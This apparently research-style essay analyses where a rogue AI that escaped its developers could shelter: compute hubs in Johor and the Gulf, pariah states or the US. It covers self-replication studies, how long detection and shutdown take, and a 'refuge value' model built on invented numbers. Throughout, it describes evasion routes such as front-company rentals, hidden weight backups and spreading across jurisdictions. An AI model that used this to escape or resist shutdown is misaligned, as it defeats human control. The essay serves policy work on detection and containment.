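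The charge of negligence fits OpenAI's case less well. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers didn't yet know about. Better isolation and monitoring might still have stopped them, so the charge may be fair. A rogue AI would look for a careless host, and some tenants in Johor or Abu Dhabi probably guard their machines less well than OpenAI does.

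### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic has also studied whether an AI needs a data center. Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices. Such a network would have no central point to switch off.

The study had three main parts, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes in detail:

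- A model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware.
- Fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, jointly ran Gemma4-26B at 0.39 tokens per second.
- GLM-5.2 spread a small model across eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, and reached seven of them in the fifth.

The study did not show a small model spreading by itself. GLM-5.2 directed the spread from a separate server because the simulated devices could not hold it, and the model it installed was different and much weaker. The other open-weight models failed to complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Zhou and Freeman project that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts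 self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studies botnets (networks of hijacked devices), objected that the break-in was trivial. He also doubts that each device would get a full copy. He thinks most devices in a real network would more likely run a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere.

Speed is the larger problem. At 0.39 tokens per second, a thousand tokens take about 43 minutes. Anthropic estimated that a small model running on TV boxes would need between 28 and 150 hours to set itself up on a new device. Two million hijacked devices, as many as one of the largest known botnets had at its peak, would provide about as much computing power for AI as 40 H100s. Anyone can rent the five servers that hold that many H100s for $100 to $160 an hour together, so an AI with a few thousand dollars and a plausible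 name would do far better to rent servers than to hijack devices.

However, a botnet can do harm without much computing power. In 2016 Mirai, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices that used no AI, knocked Amazon, Reddit and other large sites offline for many users. A slow AI that could keep finding new devices might be a serious nuisance for years without ever running in a hub.

Some agents might not need their own copy of a model's weights. *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away* describes a program that uses stolen credentials to run on a commercial AI service. *personality self replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents that spread without copying the model behind them. Such an agent depends on the company that runs the model, which could close the account once it noticed. The location of the chips therefore matters less for these agents than how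 carefully the company watches its users.

### When a hub matters

A hub offers little that an AI running one copy of itself, or a few dozen, could not find elsewhere. Many countries have suitable servers, above all the United States, and Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The AI would have reason to prefer a hub only if people there took longer to find it or to act.

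A population of 625 copies of GLM-5.2, however, would need about 10,000 H100s, and few countries have that many for rent. The AI could spread the copies over a hundred small accounts. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI after training, warns that many small deployments could together rival one large one while each stays too small to detect. But every account would need its own name and payments, and each would give somebody another chance to notice. In a hub with many large foreign customers, the AI could use fewer, bigger accounts.

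Further training depends even more on large sites, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and scattered machines do this too slowly. Modest training still needs few chips. At a realistic 40 percent of their top speed, about 100 H100s could do 10^23 operations in a month, which is more than enough to adapt an existing model to new tasks. Training a model at the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H100s almost ten months at the same efficiency, and renting them would cost $175 million to $280 million.

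An AI with that plan would need either a very rich backer or a willing host, and would have to use half the capacity of a site like Humain's first 14 MW for most of a year. Operators and chip suppliers would know they had a customer that large, even if they were wrong about who it was.

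## Who could switch it off, and how fast

If investigators traced a series of attacks to a program running on rented chips in Johor or Abu Dhabi, the company that administers the servers could stop it fastest, by closing the account or turning the servers off. If the company refused, the host government could order it to act, or could have the power cut. If the government also refused, Washington could threaten to cut off its supply of chips, and after that only force would be left. Each later step would involve people who know less about the machines and take longer to decide.

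The AI could use that time to copy itself. The uncompressed weights of GLM-5.2 would cross a 10-gigabit connection in about 20 minutes, and agents in Palisade Research's tests needed an hour at most to set up a smaller model. If a rogue AI detects the search and can reach another suitable server, a shutdown that takes days will probably miss some copies.

### Finding the machine

Investigators usually start with the victim's records, which show the network address an attack came from. The address leads to a company, but its server may only have been relaying traffic from elsewhere. Investigators need the company's logs to tell which customer was using the address and where the instructions came from.

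American officials would depend on foreign companies from the start. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises that the research organization RAND ran in 2025. Participants played the president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack that turned out to be the work of rogue AI agents. They concluded that the government could directly observe little of an AI's behavior and would need information from the owners and operators of the affected networks.

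They also found that the right response depended on who was responsible, and that the possible responses were incompatible. An attack by China would have been an act of war, while a rogue AI would have required quick cooperation with China to lock down networks. The same confusion could easily arise in Johor. If an attack came from a data hall leased by a Chinese company, Washington might spend days preparing to confront Beijing while the AI carried on.

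The one-week wait for attribution in the exercises was the designers' choice, but real cases are not much faster, as OpenAI's delay in noticing the Hugging Face break-in shows.

Participants in the exercises wanted to isolate suspect data centers regardless of who was behind the attack, and they considered this a "no-regret" option. A host government would probably disagree, since isolating a data center cuts off all its customers. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and each exercise lasted two hours, so the results are better evidence of what Washington would want than of what it could do.

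### The operator's decision

Closing an account or turning off a server takes minutes once someone decides to. Whoever administers the servers makes that decision, and that could be OpenAI or Oracle at Stargate UAE and a Chinese tenant in Johor.

Deciding to cut off a customer may take much longer than doing it. An employee on duty might get a message from a stranger who claims that a paying customer is an AI. The employee would have to check the claim and find out whether the contract allows a suspension. Katten advises operators to write a right to suspend service into their contracts, which suggests that some contracts don't clearly include one. An AI that rents through a front company could also answer the operator's questions, or have the company's human director complain.

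The operator would do better to disconnect the servers from the network at once, to stop further copying, but leave them switched on, to preserve what is in memory. This should happen before anyone asks the customer for an explanation, because asking warns the AI. Participants in the RAND exercises wanted to capture and study versions of the AI, which is impossible if an administrator has wiped the machine.

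Operators could settle much of this beforehand. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends "circuit breakers", automatic measures such as kill switches and limits on how fast a system may act. If a circuit breaker fails, he wants it to leave the system disconnected. He considers circuit breakers best suited to accidents because they are easy to reset. Against an AI that resists, he prefers measures that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The difference matters less for a single suspicious account, since an operator can cut it off automatically and refuse to restore service until it has checked the account.

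### What the host government can do

Police in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia can presumably seize computers used in a crime, but whether they can identify a crime depends on how the AI gained access. If it broke into the servers, the lawful customer is a victim and will want help. If it rented them through a front company and pays on time, police may have no obvious offense to cite until they link the AI to an attack.

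Malaysia reversed its position on Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix within two weeks and opened an investigation, which shows that a government can change course that quickly. But opening an investigation is a smaller step than seizing servers, and by then Megaspeed was at the center of an international scandal.

The Gulf governments could order a shutdown through G42 or Humain, and may not need a court to do it. In Abu Dhabi, the G42 group could also cut power to American companies' machines in its buildings. Malaysia's government would have to deal with private landlords and tenants, though it could ask the national utility to cut power to a site.

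A foreign government can make a formal request through mutual legal assistance, in which one state uses its legal powers on behalf of another. These requests typically pass through ministries and courts, and mainly serve to collect evidence for criminal cases. They are therefore better suited to finding out who set up the front company than to stopping a program that can copy itself within an hour. Direct contact between police forces, or between the FBI and an American operator, should be faster. In the UAE, the resident BIS officer might help with introductions.

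A host government might not have the authority to shut down every server on its territory. EnterpriseAM describes the "digital embassy", a set of servers that one state keeps in another's territory but governs under its own laws. Since 2019 Estonia has stored copies of its core databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian permission. If a hub offered foreign governments the same terms, its police would need a foreign government's permission to reach a suspect machine. The consultant Jesse Marks calls this arrangement "a big ask" of any host.

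### Why a host might wait

The rent would give a host government little reason to keep a rogue AI running. For 750 H100s it would be at most about $72,000 a day, which could be most of a small operator's income but means little to a government that hopes to import hundreds of thousands of chips. The hub's reputation matters more. In September 2026 Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, where it was supposed to take a fifth of the capacity. Officials looking for tenants won't want a reputation for seizing customers' servers on a foreign government's word, or for sheltering a rogue AI.

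Doubt about the accusation is probably the most important cause of delay. An honest official in Kuala Lumpur might reasonably ask how the United States knows that the customer is an AI and not a criminal, a Chinese company or a badly configured program. The evidence may come from intelligence that it doesn't want to share. The official would also have to weigh national pride and the interests of other tenants, particularly if the only way to stop the customer is to shut down a whole data hall.

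But a host has strong reasons to act once it believes the accusation. A program that breaks into foreign computers can also break into local ones, and this one is already inside a network that may serve the host's own banks and ministries. Marks points out that a state can't move such services abroad as easily as a large cloud company can. The government would therefore be more afraid of the AI but also more reluctant to cut the power. It would want the operator to find the exact servers, so the decision would again depend on the company that administers them.

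None of the three governments has an evident interest in keeping an uncontrolled AI running, whereas a sanctioned state might refuse to help on principle. A hub's government would most likely act within days of receiving convincing evidence, although nobody has tested this. Preparing the evidence could easily take longer.

### Washington's levers

If the host did refuse, most of what Washington could do would affect future chips and not the machines the AI was using.

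| Lever | Who decides | Machines already running | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account or server | The company that administers it | Stops them | No effect |
| Seizing servers | The host's police or courts | Stops them | No effect |
| Cutting a hall's power or network | Landlord, utility or host government | Stops them or cuts them off, with everyone else in the hall | No effect |
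| Requiring a license for a new use of installed chips | BIS | Works only if the operator obeys, and only for restricted companies | Refusal to obey could end supplies |
| Refusing export licenses | BIS | No direct effect | Stops them |
| Ending approved status in the UAE | BIS | No direct effect | Makes a license necessary |
| Entity List | BIS | No direct effect, though parts may run short | Makes a license necessary |
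| Import restrictions | The US government | No direct effect | No effect, but hurts the country's exports |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once a dangerous system has been trained, controls have to focus on whether it can be run. Export controls are seriously limited here, because refusing to deliver chips next year doesn't stop a trained system from running.

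The exception in the table is the November 2026 rule, which can also apply to chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review. BIS could use it to tell an operator in Johor that continuing a service breaks American law, but only if it could show that a company from a restricted country was behind the rogue AI. Even then, the machines would still work if the operator ignored BIS.

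BIS can change its rules quickly. Its July rule for the UAE took effect the day the Federal Register put it on display, because rules under the Export Control Reform Act are exempt from the usual delay. BIS could presumably remove G42 or Core42 from the list of approved entities just as quickly, without waiting for their status to lapse in April 2027. Approved companies also remain subject to the controls in part 744 of the EAR, which include the Entity List.

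The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 29 entries in October 2025, including one in the UAE. The process can be slow when the agencies disagree, as with Megaspeed, which BIS listed 17 months after Nvidia had stopped supplying it. An emergency would presumably speed up the process. A private threat could also work within hours, even if carrying it out would take months.

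A threat to stop chip deliveries is stronger when a country still expects many chips. All three hubs have built only a small part of what they plan, so they would lose a great deal if deliveries stopped now. They would lose less once their sites were finished, although they would still want to replace old chips every few years.

Cutting off Abu Dhabi would also hurt American companies such as OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the large American cloud companies and the Gulf. The decision would be mostly the president's, because, as Hancock reports, the executive branch controls export licenses and Congress has little direct power over them. A president would probably threaten a cutoff privately and settle for quick action against one set of servers.

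### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran's attacks in 2026 show what force does to a data center. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. By March 2, drones had hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage in some places.

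Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centers. Customers can spread their work over several zones in case one fails. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this arrangement failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. All three UAE zones had problems, and the outages affected some banking operations. At the end of April, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted and Amazon had suspended billing there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

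Bahrain suffered more. After the first zone was damaged in March, Amazon began advising customers to move to other regions. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most had done so before a second zone failed in April and the whole region became unavailable. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site again, and Iranian state media claimed the missiles had destroyed it.

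In September Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain data network or one of its three UAE zones. Data that customers had stored only there was lost. Amazon was still repairing the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers of the lost UAE zone had restarted elsewhere from backups or from copies of data that were still accessible, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026).

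A military attack can therefore put a data center out of action for more than half a year, and some of the damage is permanent. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit the Bahrain site because it supplied intelligence to the American military, but the same attacks also disrupted banks and ordinary businesses. An attack meant to stop one program on three servers would cause similar disruption.

The customers' experience suggests that this is an unreliable way to destroy a rogue AI. An AI with a backup in another country would have survived, as most customers' work did. If it had been renting from Amazon under a company's name, it would also have received the advice to leave, several weeks before the Bahrain region went down, and could have asked Amazon's support staff for help moving.

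The United States seems very unlikely to bomb a data center in Malaysia or the UAE, especially one full of American companies' machines. Iran was attacking countries that hosted its enemy's bases, whereas the United States would be attacking a partner. Secretly breaking into the AI's servers or cutting a network cable would do less damage to the partnership and to other tenants, but either would still violate the host's sovereignty if it hadn't agreed.

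*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines more extreme measures against an AI that has already spread around the world: a global internet shutdown, high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics, and specialized AI tools that would fight the rogue system. Gruetzemacher thinks shutting down critical infrastructure could affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water, and would do it only if humanity was about to lose control permanently. Nothing so far has come close to justifying such measures.

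### Copies elsewhere

Investigators have fought many botnets by seizing the servers that send commands, which leaves the hijacked devices without instructions. That could work against an AI built like the University of Toronto's worm, in which many weak machines relied on a few that held the model. It would work much less well if every machine held a complete copy, because investigators would have to find and shut down all of them at nearly the same time.

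Gruetzemacher expects that an incident will usually involve either one data center or many, since an AI that has spread to a second site can probably spread further. He describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on a few identifiable machines. During that period, a hub's operator could end the incident alone. After that, several governments would have to cooperate, and the AI would keep running until the slowest of them acted.

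A copy can also survive without running. Weights can be kept in ordinary storage without AI chips, and GLM-5.2's would fit on a single large hard drive. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among hijacked household devices and leaves a small program to follow the news. When governments relax their emergency measures, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. He concedes that a model running across such devices might be extremely slow, and the AI would first have to collect many passwords. A forgotten backup in a rented storage account is simpler and seems much more likely.

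Governments therefore have to find stored copies before they reconnect anything, or, in his view, they will face the same problem again. The best lead would be the operator's network logs, which may show where the program sent large files in the days before the shutdown. If the operator doesn't keep such logs, or deletes them after a week, switching off the servers could also end the investigation.

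## Hubs compared with pariah states

A government that ignores Washington can protect a rogue AI only if the country has computers that can run it. Iran, North Korea and Russia don't publish counts of their AI chips, but the available evidence suggests that Russia could run hundreds of copies of a large open-weight model, while Iran and North Korea could probably run at least a few copies of a smaller one.

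### Chips, power and networks in Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has the most hardware of the three. In 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine ended legal supplies, the internet company Yandex reported three supercomputers containing 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips in total, equal to about 1,200 H100s in TPP. Smugglers have added more since. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia within five months, after importing servers of the same type from Malaysia. Each server of that type holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained about 8,900 H100s.

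Together these come to roughly 10,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the computing power that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025. Russia's total is probably higher, because other companies have chips too. Sber, the state-owned bank behind the GigaChat models, uses stockpiled Western chips and Chinese ones, and wants to buy Huawei's newer Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

Russia is having trouble adding computing capacity. Sber lists a shortage of computing power among the main constraints on AI in the country. Xpert.Digital, a commentary site, cites a study that found 38 halted data-center projects in three years and a 41.6 percent fall in the number under active construction between May 2023 and May 2026. In Moscow and St. Petersburg, a new data center can wait more than a year for a grid connection, while other regions have spare electricity, according to www1.ru's *Russian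 Data Centers Risk Halting AI Training Due to Energy Shortage* (2025).

Russian data centers also have few foreign customers. The economist Aleksei Kiselev argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) that no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its clients' data. The most successful Russian technology companies now operate abroad, and one of them, Nebius, plans to rent out chips at Oxagon in Saudi Arabia. To rent chips in Russia, a rogue AI would therefore need a plausible Russian customer and a payment method that still works under sanctions.

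Iranian officials have made claims about AI computing that go beyond what anyone has confirmed. In April 2025 Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, told parliament that his office had put much of its resources into graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, according to *Iran making heavy investment in buying GPUs*. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* reported his later promise of a national "GPU farm" by that date. Neither report gives a number of chips. The National (2025) reported that sanctions block Nvidia's sales to Iranian companies. The security company Recorded Future found in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* that sanctions and isolation had severely limited the country's AI plans.

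An AI in Iran would also have unreliable power and internet access. The country has had repeated blackouts, and in June 2025, during its war with Israel, the government cut off most international internet traffic for several days. A program could keep running through such a cutoff if it had electricity, but it couldn't reach anyone abroad.

North Korea seems to have the least computing power. The Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean research body, found in June 2026 that the country relied on older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips for military work, surveillance and hacking, according to a summary on Ground News. The institute's previous report, in November 2025, named one card that North Korean researchers had used. Particle.news' *South Korean Report* calls it the "RTX 2700", which doesn't exist and is probably a slip for the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018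 with 8 GB of memory. Two of those cards would have barely enough memory to hold Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits per parameter. GLM-5.2 would need 47 of them at the same compression, and would run very slowly.

Some North Korean agencies may have better machines. In January 2026, an unnamed source in China told Daily NK, a news site that covers North Korea, that hacking and military research agencies were ordering top-of-the-line GPUs, which trading companies smuggle across the Chinese border. The source gave no quantities. Even if the source is right, the chips belong to some of the most closely guarded organizations in the world.

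North Korea's network is another obstacle. The country has only about 1,000 internet addresses of its own and reaches the rest of the world through China and Russia. In NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, a defector said the country's main difficulties in AI were getting internet access, foreign contacts and high-performance hardware. Someone could still bring in a model file on a hard drive, but getting useful work out unnoticed would be harder, since foreign intelligence services watch those few connections closely.

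### China

China faces many of the same American restrictions as the pariah states, but it has far more computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 15 percent in March 2025, compared with 75 percent for the United States. Epoch AI estimated from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. The world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI (2026), so 10 percent would be about 1.7 million. That is fairly close to the Chinese total of about 2 million implied by Epoch's smuggling estimate.

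Growth in computing power depends heavily on foreign hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

A rogue AI would find enough chips in China. But the Chinese government supervises its networks closely, requires customers of internet services to register under their real names, and has shown no tolerance for programs outside its control, so it would have its own reasons to remove a rogue AI. Mistrust would be the main cause of delay, because Beijing might suspect that an American warning about a program in a Chinese data center was an attempt to see inside it. China is therefore a poor example of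 a pariah state, although an AI might last a long time there if the two governments spent that time accusing each other.

### The case for a hub

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of hubs and pariah states as refuges for a rogue AI. The case for hubs is therefore an inference from their chips, customers and enforcement record.

A rogue AI in a hub could rent good hardware from a company that wants its business. Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, far more than anyone has documented in all three pariah states combined. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 GW of AI capacity, according to the Middle East Institute. A foreign startup with a heavy workload and a new bank account would look ordinary in these hubs but very strange in Tehran.

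Hubs have also been slow to look for hidden customers. Megaspeed's missing chips and the Malaysian government's ignorance about Chinese tenants suggest that a small tenant who pays on time could stay unnoticed for months.

The weakness of this case is that the operator or host government would probably stop the AI soon after somebody noticed it. If operators were good at spotting suspicious accounts, a hub would offer a rogue AI very little.

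### The case for a pariah state

*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that by the time a company noticed an escape, the AI could have "begged refuge in the datacenter of some rogue state". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, have in mind an AI much smarter than people, and the page lists smaller copies on stolen computers as an alternative. John Thickstun's scenario of copies in Russia also relies on a government that won't help.

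Outsiders have no company to contact about a data center in a pariah state. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, describes operators as legal "hooks" through which their home government can reach sites abroad. The US government has such a hook in Riyadh if Amazon runs the servers there, but a military data center in Pyongyang has no such operator. Threatening to stop chip deliveries would also achieve nothing, because North Korea already can't lawfully buy advanced chips.

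A pariah state's government might even want the AI. A program that could break into banks would be valuable to North Korea, whose operatives stole $2 billion in 2025, according to a headline on Fortune's *North Korea* page. Such a government would protect the program as long as the program brought in money.

However, a host that wants a useful hacking tool has no reason to let an uncontrolled one use its scarce chips. The AI could offer to work for the host, but the host could copy the AI's weights, limit its network access or retrain it. Kiselev describes how members of Iran's elite took over successful technology companies from their founders, who could not defend their rights in court. An AI that earned money there would have even less protection.

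A pariah state is not necessarily safe from attack either, as the bombing of Iran in 2026 showed. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, which make an open strike much less likely, but not a cyberattack. A rogue AI trying to avoid foreign capture would therefore be much better off in Russia than in Iran, and Russia also has more chips.

### The case for neither

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. An AI that needs only a few servers could rent them in Virginia or Texas, where a new customer attracts no attention and the November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't apply.

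A rogue AI could also use several countries at once. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found public cloud regions in 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. If the AI ran copies in ten countries, investigators would have to deal with ten governments. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats an AI confined to a few easily located data centers as the optimistic scenario, and warns that tracking down a more widespread one could be "effectively impossible".

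Although these machines are in many countries, a few large companies control most of them, which makes it harder for a rogue AI to spread. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. If one of them identified a suspicious account in Frankfurt, it could search for related accounts in all its regions without asking any government. But the other 29 percent still amounts to about 5 million H100s, based on Stanford HAI's total. AI developers keep much of that for themselves, but smaller cloud companies rent out the rest, and some of them surely check their customers poorly.

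This is the most convincing of the three answers for one copy of an AI, or a few dozen. Its main weakness is that American investigators can get a warrant quickly, but they must first know where to look, and an AI in Texas could be as hard to find as one in Johor.

### A simple model

The disagreement is easier to see with a formula:

Refuge value = usable computing × chance of getting in × (time to detection + time to removal)

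Usable computing means the chips the AI could get for itself, not all the chips in the country. The chance of getting in is for a single attempt. Time to detection runs from the AI's arrival until someone able to start a shutdown knows the AI is there, and time to removal runs from then until the machines stop. With computing in H100s and time in days, the result is the number of H100-days the AI could expect from one attempt.

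All the numbers below are invented. They reflect the arguments above, but nobody has measured any of them.

| Invented value | Hub | Pariah state |
|---|---|---|
| Usable computing | 100 H100s | 50 H100s |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 2% |
| Time to detection | 60 days | 30 days |
| Time to removal | 10 days | 700 days |
| Refuge value | 1,400 H100-days | 730 H100-days |

The pariah state gets a shorter detection time because it has few chips and few strangers using them. Its 700 days for removal assume that the government mostly lets the AI keep running. On these numbers the hub is worth almost twice as much, but small changes can reverse the ranking:

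| Change to one invented value | Hub | Pariah state | Better refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub takes 1 day to remove the AI, not 10 | 1,220 | 730 | Hub |
| The hub takes 20 days to detect the AI, not 60 | 600 | 730 | Pariah state |
| The pariah state's government turns the AI off after 60 days, not 700 | 1,400 | 90 | Hub |
| The chance of getting into the pariah state is 4%, not 2% | 1,400 | 1,460 | Pariah state |
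| The pariah state's government wants the AI, so the chance is 50% | 1,400 | 18,250 | Pariah state |

In a hub, quick removal makes little difference because the AI spends most of its time there undetected. A government that wants to make its data centers less attractive to a rogue AI should therefore prioritize detecting suspicious accounts over speeding up court orders. In a pariah state, the AI's prospects depend almost entirely on whether the government would welcome it or merely refuse to discuss it with foreigners. Refusal slows removal but doesn't help the AI get in.

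The answer also depends on what "better refuge" means. Once inside, the AI lasts 730 days in the pariah state and 70 in the hub. If the chance of getting in counts but the number of chips doesn't, the two are almost equal, at 14.6 and 14 days. The hub's lead in the first table comes entirely from its larger supply of computing power. That lead would matter to an AI trying to run many copies of itself, but hardly at all to one trying only to survive.

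The United States would be nearly as good a refuge for a rogue AI as the hub. With the same computing power, chance of getting in and time to detection as the hub, but removal in two days, its refuge value would be 1,240. If detection is equally slow everywhere, a cooperative government reduces the value by only about a tenth.

The formula treats computing and detection time as independent, but an AI that uses more chips also spends more and is likely to attract attention sooner. It also ignores the minimum number of chips a model needs. If a model needs 16 H100s, ten are worth nothing to it. Finally, the formula covers one attempt in one country, whereas an AI with enough money could open five accounts in a hub and keep a stored copy somewhere else. Repeated attempts help most in hubs, because a rejected application for a cloud account has little consequence, while a failed break-in at a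 North Korean military agency could raise an alarm.

### Where illicit online activity has settled

Criminals also need servers, connections and time, so where they operate offers a rough test of the model. If a hostile government is the main attraction, their operations should cluster in places such as Iran and North Korea. If good infrastructure and slow enforcement matter more, they should cluster in well-connected places where officials look away or don't notice.

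Criminal hosting supports the second prediction, with a qualification. "Bulletproof" hosting companies rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on one of them, Zservers, which was based in Barnaul, Russia, and served the ransomware group LockBit. The same month, Dutch police took 127 of the company's servers offline in Amsterdam. Its operators were in a country that would not hand them over, but many of its machines were in one of Europe's best-connected cities.

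Some criminal hosts operate in countries with cooperative governments. CyberBunker served illegal online marketplaces from a former military bunker in western Germany for about six years, until police raided it in September 2019. German authorities were willing to act, but they needed years to build a case.

Online scam operations have chosen somewhat different places, such as Myanmar and Cambodia, which are not pariahs in the way North Korea is. The UN human rights office estimated in August 2023 that criminal groups were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Cambodia has tourism, banks and foreign investors, and the scam compounds in Myanmar are mostly in border areas where armed groups have more power than the government. In February 2025 Thailand cut off the electricity it supplied to some of these areas, and compounds there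 switched to generators and satellite internet.

Scam operations thus seem to prefer places where someone local protects them and the central government is weak or complicit. The three hubs don't fit this description well. Places that do fit it have few advanced chips, and American rules help keep chips scarce there. Katten's list of D:5 countries includes Cambodia and Burma (Myanmar).

People who evade sanctions depend on partly cooperative countries too. North Korea's stolen money has to pass through places connected to the world's financial system. In May 2025 the US Treasury accused Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, of laundering at least $4 billion in illicit funds over about three and a half years, including $37 million from North Korean thefts. North Korean IT workers get remote jobs under false identities with help from Americans, according to Fortune. In the chip trade,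 C4ADS (2026) describes Megaspeed as having a "web" of owners that may have ties to China.

These cases suggest that a rogue AI would be more likely to find refuge in a hub than in a pariah state, but they aren't similar enough to a rogue AI's situation to settle the question. The best-known cases are the ones police or sanctions officials have found, so operations in North Korea or Iran may be missing from the record. Ordinary criminal hosting also runs on cheap servers, which are available in nearly every country, while an AI needs specialized chips, which favors hubs and the United States.

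Scam bosses can build personal ties that an AI would lack, by bribing a police chief, marrying into a powerful family or offering jobs to a village. They also have more to lose from a slow investigation, since they risk prison and can't move hundreds of workers in an hour. An AI could leave a copy in another country and carry on, so local protection would matter less to it, and opening accounts quickly in many places would matter more. The history of scam operations therefore probably understates how well a rogue AI could do without any single refuge.

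### People in a sanctioned state, machines in a hub

The Zservers arrangement suggests that a hub and a pariah state together could offer a stronger refuge than either alone. People in a sanctioned state could rent machines in a hub and run a rogue AI there. The AI would have good chips, and its human helpers would be out of reach.

People in restricted countries already use chips in other countries for ordinary AI work. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there.

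North Korea could do the same through shell companies, according to an analysis on the Stimson Center think tank's website 38 North, reported by Data Center Dynamics. The analysis did not accuse any cloud provider of dealing with the country. In *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies also names cloud services as a sanctions risk, and notes that North Korean researchers have applied machine learning to surveillance and wargaming. Neither source documents North Korea actually renting computing power.

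Suppose a North Korean hacking unit rents 40 servers in Johor through a Singapore company and uses an AI agent to steal cryptocurrency. At first the agent would be a tool, but it would become a rogue AI if it began to keep some of the money and rent servers for itself. By then it would already have false identities, stolen funds and practice at hiding. The unit might not notice for a while, and even if it did, it would have nobody abroad to warn.

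The November 2026 rule nearly covers this case, because the Singapore company would count as restricted if its ultimate parent were headquartered in North Korea. But 40 servers with eight H100s each have only about 5 million TPP, less than half the rule's threshold, yet they could run 20 copies of GLM-5.2. BIS's older control would apply to this rental only if the unit used more than half of the data center's computing power. American sanctions ban American companies from selling any services to North Korea, but an American cloud company could unknowingly break that ban if the shell company had convincing papers.

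In the model, a skilled human sponsor mainly raises the chance of getting in. If that chance rose from 20 to 50 percent and the hub's other values stayed the same, the refuge value would be 3,500 H100-days, two and a half times the value without a sponsor. The sponsor could also open a new account after each shutdown and keep a copy of the weights where foreign police can't seize it.

A North Korean sponsor would also have disadvantages. American and South Korean intelligence agencies follow North Korean hackers closely, and investigators can often trace stolen cryptocurrency between digital wallets. An AI that rented servers with that money might be easier to find than one that earned a modest income from freelance programming. If investigators found it, the operator in Johor could turn the servers off as quickly as any others, but nobody could arrest the people who had rented them.
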